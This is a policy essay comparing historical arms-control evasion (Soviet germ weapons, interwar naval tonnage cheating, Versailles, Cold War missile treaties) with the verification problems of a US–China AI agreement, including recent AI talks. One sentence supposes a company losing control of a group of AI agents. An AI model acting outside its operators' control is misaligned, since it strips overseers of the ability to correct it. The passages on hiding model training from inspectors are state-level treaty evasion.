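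Few hawks use the Biopreparat example. Dodge and Hochberg cite Soviet cheating in general but mention neither Biopreparat nor the Biological Weapons Convention. The 2023 paper *Stop the AI Pause* covers the Soviet breach in one sentence. James Lewis, who thinks calls for an AI agreement are premature, compares AI with biological weapons in CEPA's *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, but says only that Russia assembled stockpiles.

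Researchers looking for ways to govern AI have given the case more weight. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) blames the failure to detect Biopreparat on the convention's "lack of any robust verification measures and its reliance on self-reporting". Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make verification a key part of their draft AI treaty because the parties would not trust each other. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) wrongly lists the convention among treaties that provide for third-party verification, although it has no inspectorate.

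### What the West suspected and why it did little

American analysts had suspected for decades that Vozrozhdeniye Island, in the Aral Sea, was a biological test site. But in 1969 the CIA thought Soviet commanders were sceptical of germ weapons, and this view informed Nixon's decision to give up America's own. After the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, an interagency committee found a "high probability" that the plant there was still part of an active weapons programme. The State Department dissented because it saw too little evidence of current production, according to its *Intelligence Assessment* of March 1980.

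Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA consulted, also distrusted the mostly second-hand reports from Soviet doctors, according to documents at the National Security Archive. In 1986, the Defense Intelligence Agency's *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat* publicly accused Moscow of violating the treaty, but it put the Sverdlovsk leak at 10 kilograms of anthrax. Smithson puts it at about 100 grams, and quotes the CIA's arms control chief as saying that such estimates "never had a whole lot of credibility". Analysts were right about the violation, but they overstated some details and had little idea how large the violation was until Pasechnik arrived.

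Washington also had other treaties to protect. In March 1980 an American diplomat assured Soviet officials that the United States did not wish to "cast a shadow" over the convention or any other disarmament treaty, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*. Later that year, Secretary of State Edmund Muskie gave the Soviet ambassador a note, reproduced in *Message From Secretary of State Muskie to President Carter*, warning that the unresolved outbreak could affect ratification of SALT II, a nuclear arms treaty. The convention allowed a country to complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

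Davis blames "nuclear blindness", the belief that only the size of the explosion matters. After 1972 Western governments closed intelligence desks and lost the specialists who understood germ weapons. In 1979 a senior British official called the threat "nebulous".

Such delays would be disastrous in an AI agreement. The Sverdlovsk accident happened four years after the convention took effect, and Pasechnik defected more than fourteen years after. In Gan's main example, America would have at most twelve months to discover a secret Chinese programme and restart its own. An accident or a defector might still expose such a programme in time, but although 65,000 people worked on Soviet germ weapons, no senior one reached the West until 1989.

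### What the cheating gained

The Soviet Union got little military advantage from violating the treaty. Leitenberg writes that its delivery systems were spray tanks on medium bombers and air-dropped bomblets. Neither could reach the United States beyond Alaska, which left Europe and China as targets. He found no evidence of a biological warhead for intercontinental missiles. Davis, however, says that missiles carrying plague were available before 1985, and Smithson, drawing partly on Alibek, describes plans to put smallpox and plague on the SS-18 missile.

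Even with such missiles, the Soviet Union could not have escaped American nuclear retaliation. Zilinskas suggests that generals wanted germ weapons mainly to kill survivors of a nuclear war and slow America's recovery. Because the programme was secret, it could not deter anyone. America lost little by keeping the treaty, since it had already given up these weapons and still had its nuclear arsenal. The harm came from false confidence, which left NATO countries badly prepared for a biological attack and could have led to enormous losses in a war.

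A hawk can fairly reply that a hidden AI programme would be more useful than Biopreparat was. A state can use AI for espionage or cyberattacks without revealing how capable its best model is. That model can also help to build a better one, whereas anthrax spores do not help anyone design the next weapon. If AI progress compounds, even a year of undetected work could matter more than the Soviet Union's seventeen years.

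### Soviet disbelief in American compliance

Many Soviet officials assumed that America was cheating too. Davis says Moscow could not believe that the United States would be foolish enough to abandon its germ weapons, and regarded the convention as "a worthless piece of paper". In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories that the government was converting to cancer research, and complained that the visit was superficial. Security officers told Biopreparat's scientists that the American programme continued, usually claiming that it had moved into universities and private companies.

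American agencies encouraged this belief. After Nixon's announcement, the FBI and the army used a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence, falsely, that America still had a covert offensive programme. Officials shut the operation down by mid-1971. According to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), the 2012 history said the false reports "may have led to" the huge expansion of Soviet anthrax work. Two years later, Leitenberg concluded that the reports had not affected the decision to violate the convention. Both conclusions could be true if the reports enlarged a programme that Moscow would have had anyway.

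Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence probably knew that America had stopped its biological weapons programme. Ovchinnikov and his military allies found the supposed American programme a convenient reason to ask for money, and their opponents had no inspection reports to refute them. A Chinese or American laboratory could use the same argument under an unverified AI pause. Inspections would therefore help each government restrain its own hawks as well as catch its rival cheating, provided they were thorough enough to be believed, which the health minister's tour was not.

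### Laboratories and data centres

Soviet germ factories were hard to recognise because much of their equipment also had peaceful uses. Lewis notes that early attempts to control biological weapons considered restrictions on breweries. At Stepnogorsk, analysts could identify the bunkers from above but could not tell what the factory buildings held.

A large data centre is much harder to disguise than a biological weapons facility. If 100,000 chips draw a kilowatt each, they need 100 megawatts of electricity, nearly all of which leaves the building as heat. The chips also come from a small number of suppliers. But much AI research needs far fewer chips and far less power, so it would be easier to hide.

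| | Germ weapons plant | Large data centre | AI research team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Similar to a drug factory | 100 megawatts or more | An office and some borrowed chips |
| Equipment | Fermenters and dryers with many civilian uses | Tens of thousands of advanced chips | A small share of a legal data centre |
| View from above | An ordinary factory, sometimes with bunkers | Large halls, substations and cooling equipment | Nothing unusual |
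| What can survive closure | Seed cultures in a freezer | Model weights on a drive | The researchers' knowledge |

A team looking for better training methods could work in a university or a company without attracting attention, though it would eventually need many chips to test those methods at full scale. Engineers could copy the weights of a forbidden model onto a few drives before inspectors watched them delete the original. Distilling a rival's model is also less visible than training a frontier model from scratch. A treaty that banned these activities without inspections would be about as easy to break as the Biological Weapons Convention.

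Finding a building also doesn't reveal its purpose. The Soviets did little to hide Biopreparat's buildings but concealed the work inside them. A government could similarly train a forbidden model in a known data centre by calling the work weather forecasting or customer service. To this extent, Dodge and Hochberg are right to complain that a model's use can change without any change in inventory. A cap on a country's total number of chips would avoid that problem, but inspectors would still have to find secret sites.

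Countries that cheat also adapt to the inspections they expect. Davis says Biopreparat's leaders expected arms control to become more intrusive and worked on small, mobile production plants that inspectors could not identify. A country expecting inspections of large data centres would have the same reason to develop ways of training models across many small ones.

### When inspectors did get in

The Soviet case shows that a signatory can break an unverified ban on a vast scale for many years, even when its rival suspects cheating. It is weaker evidence about bans with inspections, because negotiators had removed inspections from this treaty. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added some inspections.

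British and American experts visited seven Soviet and Russian sites between 1991 and 1994. Staff had memorised cover stories and removed incriminating equipment, but Smithson reports that the visitors still noticed chambers for testing aerosols and explosions, specialised milling machines, and far stricter containment than the supposed research needed. They concluded that their hosts were lying about plague. But the visits never reached the military laboratories, and the British and American governments did not press hard enough to force the programme to close.

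UN inspectors had stronger powers in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons before they arrived, disguised a production plant as a maker of pesticide and animal feed, and threatened its scientists with execution if they talked. By 1995 the inspectors had enough evidence to make Iraq admit producing biological weapons. Smithson treats this as proof that biological inspections can work, and says the later destruction of the plant effectively ended the programme. Davis reported in 1999 that the inspectors still had no confidence that Iraq had abandoned the programme. It took four years to get the admission from a country that had just lost a war. Inspectors under an AI treaty would need to find a secret programme within months, without the leverage of a recent military defeat.

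## The interwar naval treaties and what evasion achieved

A battleship cannot be hidden for long, unlike the germ weapons that the Soviet Union concealed inside drug factories. In the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s, rival governments limited warships, which outsiders could count easily, though they had trouble checking how much each ship weighed. Several of the governments cheated, and historians can now compare what they declared with what they built.

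After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning fleets of capital ships (battleships and the faster battlecruisers) they could hardly afford. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that they stop building and scrap much of what they had. Five countries signed the resulting treaty in February 1922. America and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons of capital ships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, which gave the three largest navies a ratio of 5:5:3. The treaty limited new capital ships to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns and, with a few exceptions, banned building any for ten years.

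The cuts were large. America gave up 771,000 tons of existing and planned ships, Britain 591,000 and Japan 415,000, according to arms control scholar Michael Krepon's *Naval Treaties* (Arms Control Wonk, 2012). In 1924 the US Navy sank its unfinished battleship *Washington* as a target.

Japan's navy had considered 70 per cent of American strength the least it could accept. It settled for 60 per cent because its leaders judged that "the Empire cannot compete with the United States numerically", as quoted in *Five Arms Control Lessons* (Costlow, 2022). America and Britain also promised not to build new bases across much of the Pacific. Goldstein and Salib expect China to refuse a deal that keeps it in second place, but Japan took one because it expected to do worse in a race. But one senior naval officer, Katō Kanji, shouted in tears that for him the war with America had begun, and less than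 thirteen years later Japan gave notice that it was leaving the treaty.

The London treaty of 1930 extended the building holiday to the end of 1936 and added limits on smaller warships. In June 1935 Britain agreed that Germany could build up to 35 per cent of British naval strength. Germany promised in return to follow the Washington limits on individual ships, according to the International Maritime Museum Hamburg's *Battleship Bismarck sunk 80 years ago* (2021). In March 1936 America, Britain and France, without Japan or Italy, signed a second London treaty that lowered the gun limit to 14 inches.

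People who say these treaties failed because members cheated often conflate three kinds of conduct. Some governments secretly built ships heavier than they declared. Some legally spent money on ships the treaties did not limit. Japan left openly, after giving the required notice.

### Ships heavier than declared

Members reported the weight of their own ships, and no inspectors checked. The official measure, standard displacement, left out fuel and reserve boiler water.

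| Ships | Declared weight (tons) | Actual weight (tons) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mogami* class cruisers, Japan | 8,500 | About 11,000 | 29% |
| *Zara* class cruisers, Italy | 10,000 | Well over 11,000 | More than 10% |
| *Littorio* class battleships, Italy | 35,000 | More than 40,000 | More than 14% |
| *Bismarck*, Germany | 35,000 | 41,700 | 19% |

Japan could legally have built cruisers of 10,000 tons, but it declared 8,500 for the *Mogami* class because the 1930 treaty also capped the combined weight of its light cruisers, at 100,450 tons according to EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty*. The four ships together exceeded their declared weight by about 10,000 tons, or a tenth of that allowance. Part of the excess was unintended. The designers had aimed for 9,500 tons, but the hulls proved unstable and their welds cracked, and the repairs added weight and reduced the ships' speed by two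 knots. The British navy's director of construction said that the Japanese "must be building their ships out of cardboard or lying" when naval intelligence reported the declared figure in 1935.

Democracies also stretched the rules. The US Navy justified two overweight aircraft carriers by claiming an extra 3,000 tons that the treaty allowed for rebuilding old ships. British designers filled the torpedo defences of the *Nelson* class with boiler water, which did not count towards the ships' treaty tonnage. France went further and openly broke its limit on new battleships in 1935, telling the British that they had no right to object after their own deal with Germany. But Japan, Italy and Germany committed the worst secret excesses, which partly supports Dodge and Hochberg's claim that treaties bind democracies more tightly.

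The extra weight did make the ships better. The Royal Museums Greenwich's *Bismarck (1939); Warship; Battleship* describes *Bismarck* and her sister *Tirpitz* as much larger, and so better protected, than most foreign battleships. *Bismarck* sank HMS *Hood*, the pride of the Royal Navy, in May 1941, but the British sank *Bismarck* on the same voyage. One or two oversized ships could not make up for a small fleet. Sweetman's *Die Gallantly* recounts that on the day Britain declared war, Erich Raeder, the head of the German navy, wrote that the navy was "in no way equipped for the great struggle with England".

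The National Interest's *Flawed* adds that *Bismarck* was probably less powerful than her reputation, because Versailles had kept German engineers from testing guns and armour as their rivals did. This complicates another claim by Dodge and Hochberg, that a compliant country learns less about a treaty-limited weapon than an unscrupulous rival does. Germany broke Versailles in many ways, but its secret design work could not replace building ships.

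Overweight ships could still have mattered if a country had built a whole fleet of them. If all of Japan's 315,000 tons of capital ships had weighed 20 per cent more than declared, its fleet would have risen from 60 to 72 per cent of America's, just above the level its admirals thought they needed to win. The building holiday prevented this, because Japan had no new battleships whose weight it could misreport. A ban on building was easier to check than a limit on size, and it left less to gain from cheating. The equivalent for AI would be a ban on new large data centres, instead of a ceiling on what each may do.

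### Building what the treaties left out

The 1922 treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many cruisers members could build. Navies promptly built to the maximum size. Costlow quotes the historian Sadao Asada, who found that Japan led the world in heavy cruisers and intended them as substitutes for battleships. Japan also designed an aircraft carrier, *Ryūjō*, to weigh less than 10,000 tons because the treaty did not count carriers that small. The members failed to agree on cruiser limits at Geneva in 1927, and did not limit cruiser fleets or count small carriers until 1930.

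Krepon calls the building holiday "a fiction" for this reason. That is true if the aim was to end naval competition, as Hughes had promised, but not if it was to stop battleship building. Apart from two ships the treaty allowed Britain, the three largest navies began no new battleships between 1922 and 1937.

A cruiser was also a poor replacement for a battleship, so the limit still reduced what each navy could do in a major battle. Under a cap on AI compute, laboratories would put more effort into better training methods, which could make up for missing chips much better than cruisers made up for missing battleships. Diplomats took eight years to close the cruiser gap, which would be far too long for an AI agreement.

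### Japan's departure

In December 1934 Japan gave two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. Its delegates walked out of the next London conference on 15 January 1936, and the treaty limits lapsed at the end of 1936. Japan laid down *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, in November 1937. The treaties no longer bound Japan by then, so *Yamato* is an example of withdrawal, not cheating.

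America therefore had almost three years' warning before work on the ship began, and seven before she entered service. Few people were alarmed. The U.S. Naval Institute recounts that American and British leaders were sure they could win a race, and that the Los Angeles Times announced, "So now for a naval race!" The 1936 treaty allowed for Japan's absence through "escalator" clauses, which let members exceed its limits if an outsider built bigger ships. Members could therefore make a measured response without abandoning the whole treaty.

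An AI agreement could copy both the notice period and the escalator clause. But a country that expected to leave could prepare during its notice period, so two years' notice would help only if inspections continued until that period ended.

### What the Allies knew about Germany

Dodge and Hochberg rely on Germany's breaches of the Treaty of Versailles, which limited its army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, submarines and military aircraft. The fullest account is *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018), a study by their own institute. Allied inspectors had the right to go anywhere in Germany at any time, but there were too few of them, and German liaison officers obstructed them and usually learned of "surprise" visits in advance. Even so, in December 1924 the inspectors reported that Germany had rebuilt its general staff, kept too much equipment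 and failed to ban the arms trade. The Allies disbanded the inspectorate in early 1927 with most of these problems unsolved.

The Allies missed some violations, including the tanks that engineers at Krupp, an arms company, developed under the name of tractors. They still knew enough to act, and failed mainly because they lacked the will. When they threatened to occupy German territory in 1920, Germany quickly met most of their demands. But when Hitler publicly renounced the military clauses in March 1935, they only protested, and three months later Britain signed a naval agreement with Germany that made German submarines legal.

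Lack of will and lack of information were connected, though. Hitler bluffed about the strength of his forces, and the French greatly overestimated them. According to Koch and colleagues, historians agree that military action in 1936 would quickly have driven the weak German force out of the demilitarised Rhineland. If inspectors had stayed in Germany, they might have shown the French that France could win. Inspections under an AI agreement could likewise reveal that a rival's secret programme was weaker than feared, and so make a firm response less frightening.

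### Whether the treaties lulled the democracies

Costlow, who also works at Dodge's institute, makes the best case that naval limits helped to cause the Pacific war. Congress hesitated to pay for new warships in the 1920s and 1930s because it expected the next treaty to limit or scrap them. British admirals also found it hard to ask for more aircraft carriers while politicians hoped for further cuts. Japan kept building during this time, but its leaders saw their advantage disappearing when America rearmed. In September 1941 they concluded that the American navy would overtake theirs after autumn 1942, which gave them a reason to attack first.

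This argument is hard to reconcile with Costlow's first lesson, that arms control mostly ratifies what governments have already decided. Congress had rejected a large naval programme before the conference met. In 1919 Britain told its armed forces to plan on the assumption that there would be no great war for ten years. Without a treaty, Britain and the United States might have built just as little while Japan faced no limits, though Japan was short of money too.

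Henry Stimson, who negotiated the 1930 treaty and ran the War Department during the Second World War, blamed Congress and the president, not the treaty, for the ships America did not build. The figures support his view. Krepon notes that in 1936 the United States did not plan to reach even the permitted strength until 1942. A limit cannot hold back a country that has not reached it, although the hope of a lower limit might.

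The charge is more convincing for the years after Japan gave notice. By then Washington and London knew the old bargain was ending, and Costlow quotes the historian John Maurer, who called trying to preserve it "a serious strategic blunder". Their mistake was responding so slowly to Japan's departure. Supporters of AI restraint could reduce the risk of a similar delay by having Congress fund idle capacity and agree in advance on when American laboratories would restart.

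Other writers defend the treaties. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Naval Arms Control Wins* (1991) treats them as an example of mutual benefit. Naval Gazing (2019), a naval history blog, accepts that cheating was extensive but calls it unfair to dismiss the treaties as ineffective or harmful to America and Britain. The defenders are right about battleships, because the treaties stopped a race that none of the three largest navies could comfortably afford, and the hidden tonnage made little difference to the war. But the treaties did not remove Japan's reasons for wanting a larger empire, and they gave its militarists a grievance. While Japan accepted naval limits, its official defence policy went from treating America as a hypothetical enemy to treating it as an inevitable one.

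### Accusations on both sides of the Cold War

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced two agreements in 1972. One capped the number of long-range missile launchers but not warheads, so both sides put several warheads on each missile, much as navies had turned to cruisers. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, banned almost all defences against missiles. Soviet military leaders later said the treaty had let them concentrate their spending on offensive missiles.

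The clearest Soviet violation in the SALT record also involved the ABM Treaty. The treaty required early-warning radars to be on a country's borders and face outward, to keep them from guiding a national missile defence. In July 1983 American intelligence found one under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Construction had begun a year or more earlier, and the receiver was to be 270 feet tall. Moscow claimed the radar was for tracking objects in space. Washington insisted for six years that the Soviets demolish it, and in 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to do so.

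The Soviets built the radar knowing that American satellites would find it, because they expected a mild response. But such radars took five to seven years to build, so America could find this one late and still have time to stop it.

Moscow made accusations too, saying that new American radars in Greenland and Britain broke the same treaty and that covers over American missile silos hid them from satellites. America never ratified the 1979 SALT II treaty, accused the Soviets of breaking it, and openly exceeded one of its limits in 1986.

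The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went much further. America and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and each sent inspectors to check the other. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, and in 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of testing a banned ground-launched cruise missile. Russia denied it and said that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could also fire banned missiles. America withdrew in 2019. Koch and colleagues, who are sceptical of much arms control, still judge that the treaty served American interests when it was signed. They also sensibly conclude from its end that negotiators should not let inspections lapse because relations have improved.

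The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991 combined cuts in long-range nuclear forces with inspections and data exchanges, and both sides met its limits by the 2001 deadline. The United States also spent more than $1 billion a year helping to secure and destroy weapons in the former Soviet Union, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2023). Under New START, signed in 2010, the Obama administration repeatedly certified that Russia was complying, though some disputes remained unresolved. Russia complained that it could not confirm that the United States had permanently converted some bombers and submarine launch tubes. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine. By then, the United States had already accused it of refusing inspections. These treaties controlled large arsenals for years, which is hard to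 reconcile with Dodge and Hochberg's broad dismissal of the Soviet and Russian record.

### Which agreements lasted

The choice of cases can make arms control look hopeless or successful. Koch and colleagues studied four agreements or sets of agreements, all of which had violators. They admit that this skews the sample, but add that agreements nobody violated are "rare indeed". This is a severe test of arms control because it counts an overweight cruiser and Biopreparat as one failure each and leaves out the battleships that nobody built.

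A bias in the other direction makes the treaties look more effective than they were. *Arms control agreements*, a statistical study of the years 1816 to 1987, found that states tend to sign treaties limiting weapons when military spending is lower than it is when they agree on rules for fighting wars. If governments sign when they already want fewer weapons, some of their later compliance would have happened anyway. The sample is also small because arms control is rare. A 2020 article in the American Political Science Review, summarised in *Arms control*, attributes this rarity to the risk that inspections thorough enough to work will expose too much.

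*Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe* compares successes with failures among 22 agreements since the First World War, which is more informative than counting violations. It examines whether great-power rivals took part, whether the limits applied to whole countries, whether states demilitarised an area, and whether they delegated the work of carrying out the agreement. The treaty on conventional forces in Europe, which Russia eventually left, delegated very little of that work, while other agreements that succeeded delegated more. This favours giving an AI treaty a standing inspectorate instead of leaving every dispute to the two governments.

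Koch and colleagues conclude that authoritarian governments are more likely to cheat. The secret breaches of the naval limits fit that pattern, but democratic Germany broke Versailles throughout the 1920s, and France openly broke its battleship limit. Koch and colleagues think that how much each side has at stake may matter most. Germany wanted to restore its power more than Britain wanted to enforce Versailles, whereas America cared about the Krasnoyarsk radar for as long as Moscow did. Germany had also signed Versailles under threat of invasion, while Japan and the Soviet Union negotiated their treaties. An AI deal that Washington and Beijing wanted would have better prospects than Versailles in both respects. It would also be bilateral, and Koch and colleagues found that two-party agreements are generally easier to enforce.

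Even critics of arms control leave room for such a deal. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, argues that negotiations almost inevitably disadvantage America unless a "Red Team" guards against officials' illusions about them. The Reagan administration set up a similar team in 1982 to work out how the Soviets might cheat, and later signed the INF Treaty.

The difference in speed is harder to overcome. A battleship or a large radar took years to build, so a government could discover a violation late, argue about it and still respond in time. Chip factories also take years to build, which makes a limit on them the closest AI equivalent of the battleship holiday. But a secret improvement in training methods could take effect within weeks on chips a country already owned.

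## China's conduct in AI talks and earlier agreements

The records of Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union are only indirect evidence about China. Chinese and American officials have been discussing AI since 2024, and China has kept some agreements on other subjects and broken others. This history helps test the charge that Beijing uses AI talks to buy time, a tactic that would work only if America gave something up during the talks.

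### From Geneva to the Beijing summit

The two governments held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council, writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Washington sent technical experts to explain the dangers both countries faced, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about American export controls on chips. His role gave him inside knowledge, but he is also arguing for a policy. China's own statement after the meeting supports his account, since it also objected to American restrictions.

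Complaining about chip controls is different from refusing to discuss safety until Washington lifts them. Even a refusal would have gained China time only if Washington had given in. Biden tightened the controls in December 2024 and again in January 2025, and his administration never held a second round of talks.

In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. McGuire calls this a sensible and important step but a poor model for limits on AI development, which would constrain China far more. Nobody outside either government can check the promise, and it probably required little of either side. But China agreed to it while the chip controls were in force.

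In July 2025, three days after the White House published its AI Action Plan, Premier Li Qiang presented a Chinese plan for global AI governance in Shanghai and proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization. The plan called for open-source sharing, help for developing countries, common technical standards and safety testing, with a central role for the United Nations. It did not cap compute or capability, so adopting it would not have slowed American laboratories. It might have given China more influence over standards and easier access to foreign technology, which are reasons for American wariness but have little to do with gaining time.

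Trump and Xi agreed to new talks on AI safety at their Beijing summit in May 2026 but had announced few details by July (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). That month, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said Beijing was willing to carry out what the leaders had agreed (Global Times, 2026, *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus*). The first session followed in September. Neither government has explained the four-month wait, which a hawk could call stalling.

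### The September dialogue and the incident channel

China's Commerce Ministry says He Lifeng and Scott Bessent lead the AI dialogue, which is part of the two countries' regular trade consultations. They held the first session during talks in New York and Washington between 20 and 23 September, agreed to create a channel for AI incidents, and promised to meet again by the end of November. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House announced the same arrangements.

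Lü Ningsi, a commentator for the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix, says in *中美经贸磋商，为元首会晤“暖场”* (2026) that Washington had kept chip controls off the agenda. China took part anyway. Its delegates at Geneva may have come mainly to talk about chips, but by September 2026 Beijing was willing to discuss AI risks without discussing chips as well. Its negotiators could still raise chips elsewhere in the same trade talks.

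Berkowitz notes that neither government has said which incidents would justify using the channel. As of 17 November, they also had not said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). If an American company lost control of a group of AI agents, officials in Washington and Beijing could reasonably disagree about whether the agreement required a call.

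ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying, a week before the two leaders met again, that he expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Of everything on the agenda, this exchange could help Chinese laboratories most. Better tests would make their models safer, but a method for finding a dangerous ability can also help engineers develop it.

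### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him saying first that the agreement covered "any military decisions", then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". He did not define "major", and the narrower version would leave each country free to use autonomous weapons in smaller operations.

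Beijing's published account doesn't mention a military agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and make sure AI always remains under human control. That is compatible with what Bessent described, but it commits China to much less. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, more than a week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

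McGuire had predicted that nuclear weapons were probably the only military capability for which both countries would give up the advantages of AI. If Bessent is right, McGuire was too pessimistic. But without a text that both sides accept, Shenzhen is weak evidence that China will limit its armed forces, and a later autonomous attack by a Chinese drone would be weak evidence that China breaks its word.

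It is unclear whether the second round of the dialogue took place. EconoTimes still described it as due on 17 November. Bessent had said the Shenzhen summit would "advance" the dialogue, so officials may have held a session there. But neither Xinhua's account of the summit nor Bessent's later remarks mention one, and neither government has published any results from a second round. If the two sides missed their deadline, they broke a small promise, and it would matter which side was responsible.

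### McGuire's case for narrow talks and maximum pressure

McGuire, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, wrote his essay before the Beijing summit. He accepts that both countries want to keep terrorists from using AI to make a biological weapon, and that preventing this will eventually require cooperation. But he thinks Beijing worries more about falling further behind America. He argues that as long as Beijing believes it can catch up, it will not accept meaningful limits, and would be unlikely to keep to them if it did.

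McGuire sees three ways to change this. Washington could loosen its chip controls, let China catch up and hope that it then behaves well. It could wait for an AI disaster frightening enough to change Chinese priorities, as the Cuban Missile Crisis changed American and Soviet ones. Or it could close every loophole in its controls and widen its lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. He recommends the third, along with a dialogue limited to safety. He expects that Chinese leaders who saw American AI pulling away and feared what it could do to them would welcome even modest limits on it. He also expects them to keep any agreement, because better American models could help catch them cheating.

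He slightly oversimplifies the history when he says that nuclear negotiations between Washington and Moscow achieved nothing of substance before the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. In 1959 both had signed the Antarctic Treaty, which banned nuclear explosions on the continent and let members inspect each other's bases. Antarctica mattered little to either of them, but the treaty shows that rivals can reach an agreement, even one that includes inspections, without a near-catastrophe first.

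McGuire also explains why China would want such a deal better than why America would offer one. A US president with a two-year and growing lead would have less reason to accept limits than the president has now. And if Beijing's main fear is falling behind, a wider gap might lead it to spend more on its own chips instead of bargaining. Bessent said in November that China had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the best chip it could buy under licence, because it was building up its own chip industry. He also thought that industry was many years behind, so McGuire can reply that China's effort would fail.

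His plan has the same weakness as Amodei's, because he would keep export controls out of the talks altogether. China could hope only for limits on American models, and it would be negotiating with a country that had just worked as hard as it could to stay ahead.

### The case for talking anyway

In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (2026), Julian Gewirtz, a former Biden adviser on China, and Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, agree that the two countries are not ready to slow down. But they think the countries still have plenty to discuss. In *The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal* (2026), Campbell also considers a sweeping agreement unlikely but sees an opening for cooperation on the worst risks.

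Other supporters of talks appeal to American self-interest. Chow cites former American officials, including Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. She said that Washington learns from talks where China is going with AI and what has worked or failed there. Without them, America would find it harder to understand Chinese vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit" them.

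How much Washington learns from the talks will depend on who attends. McGuire says Chinese diplomats in Geneva recited objections to chip controls, and such objections reveal very little about Chinese laboratories. A vice premier and a treasury secretary lead the present dialogue, and neither is an AI engineer. Chinese officials can also learn from their American counterparts, and America has more to give away because it leads in AI. Chu's argument is therefore strongest for sessions where specialists compare risks and accidents without discussing how they train their models.

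### China's record on trade and in crises

China has complied with some trade rules when other countries could show a clear breach. In 2014 it lost a case at the World Trade Organization over its limits on exports of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics, and it dropped the quotas early the next year. The United States has had much less success with complaints about hidden subsidies and pressure on foreign companies to hand over technology. Both often work through informal guidance, which leaves less proof.

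China has also failed to keep promises that were easy to check. In January 2020 it agreed to buy $200 billion more in American goods and services over two years than at 2017 levels. The economist Chad Bown calculated that it bought none of the extra $200 billion. The pandemic accounts for some of the shortfall. Better inspection would not have helped, because anyone could already follow the purchases in monthly trade figures. The United States imposed no new penalty when China missed the target.

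A more recent agreement has held up better. In October 2025, each country agreed in Kuala Lumpur to suspend some tariffs and other trade measures, and in September 2026 they extended the arrangement to 10 January 2027. Each can see whether the other has reimposed a tariff and can retaliate within days.

China has often stopped talking to the United States in a crisis. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China suspended talks on climate change, drug trafficking and the return of illegal immigrants, and cancelled several military meetings. The climate talks resumed that November. In February 2023 the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan.

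None of this suggests that talks help China catch up, since a government trying to slow America through talks would be unlikely to keep walking out of them. But the walkouts are a serious problem for an incident channel, which is most useful in the kind of crisis when Beijing has refused to answer. In Shenzhen, Xi praised cooperation that China had suspended in 2022, on drugs and on returning illegal immigrants, and again warned Trump about Taiwan.

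### Arms control and hacking

McGuire calls China's record on arms control poor, though his essay doesn't list any breaches. He could have cited missile exports. In the early 1990s China promised to follow international guidelines on them, and in 1993 the United States imposed sanctions on it for sending missile technology to Pakistan. China did, however, join the Chemical Weapons Convention, declare its former production plants and let international inspectors in. It also announced an end to its nuclear tests in 1996, although American officials have since accused it of conducting small ones in secret.

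China has never accepted a numerical limit on its nuclear forces, so it has no record of keeping or breaking one. McGuire says that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they think Soviet concessions to America contributed to the Soviet decline. Those views make China less likely to sign a cap on AI, but they do not show that it would break one. A government that takes limits this seriously might refuse an agreement it did not intend to keep.

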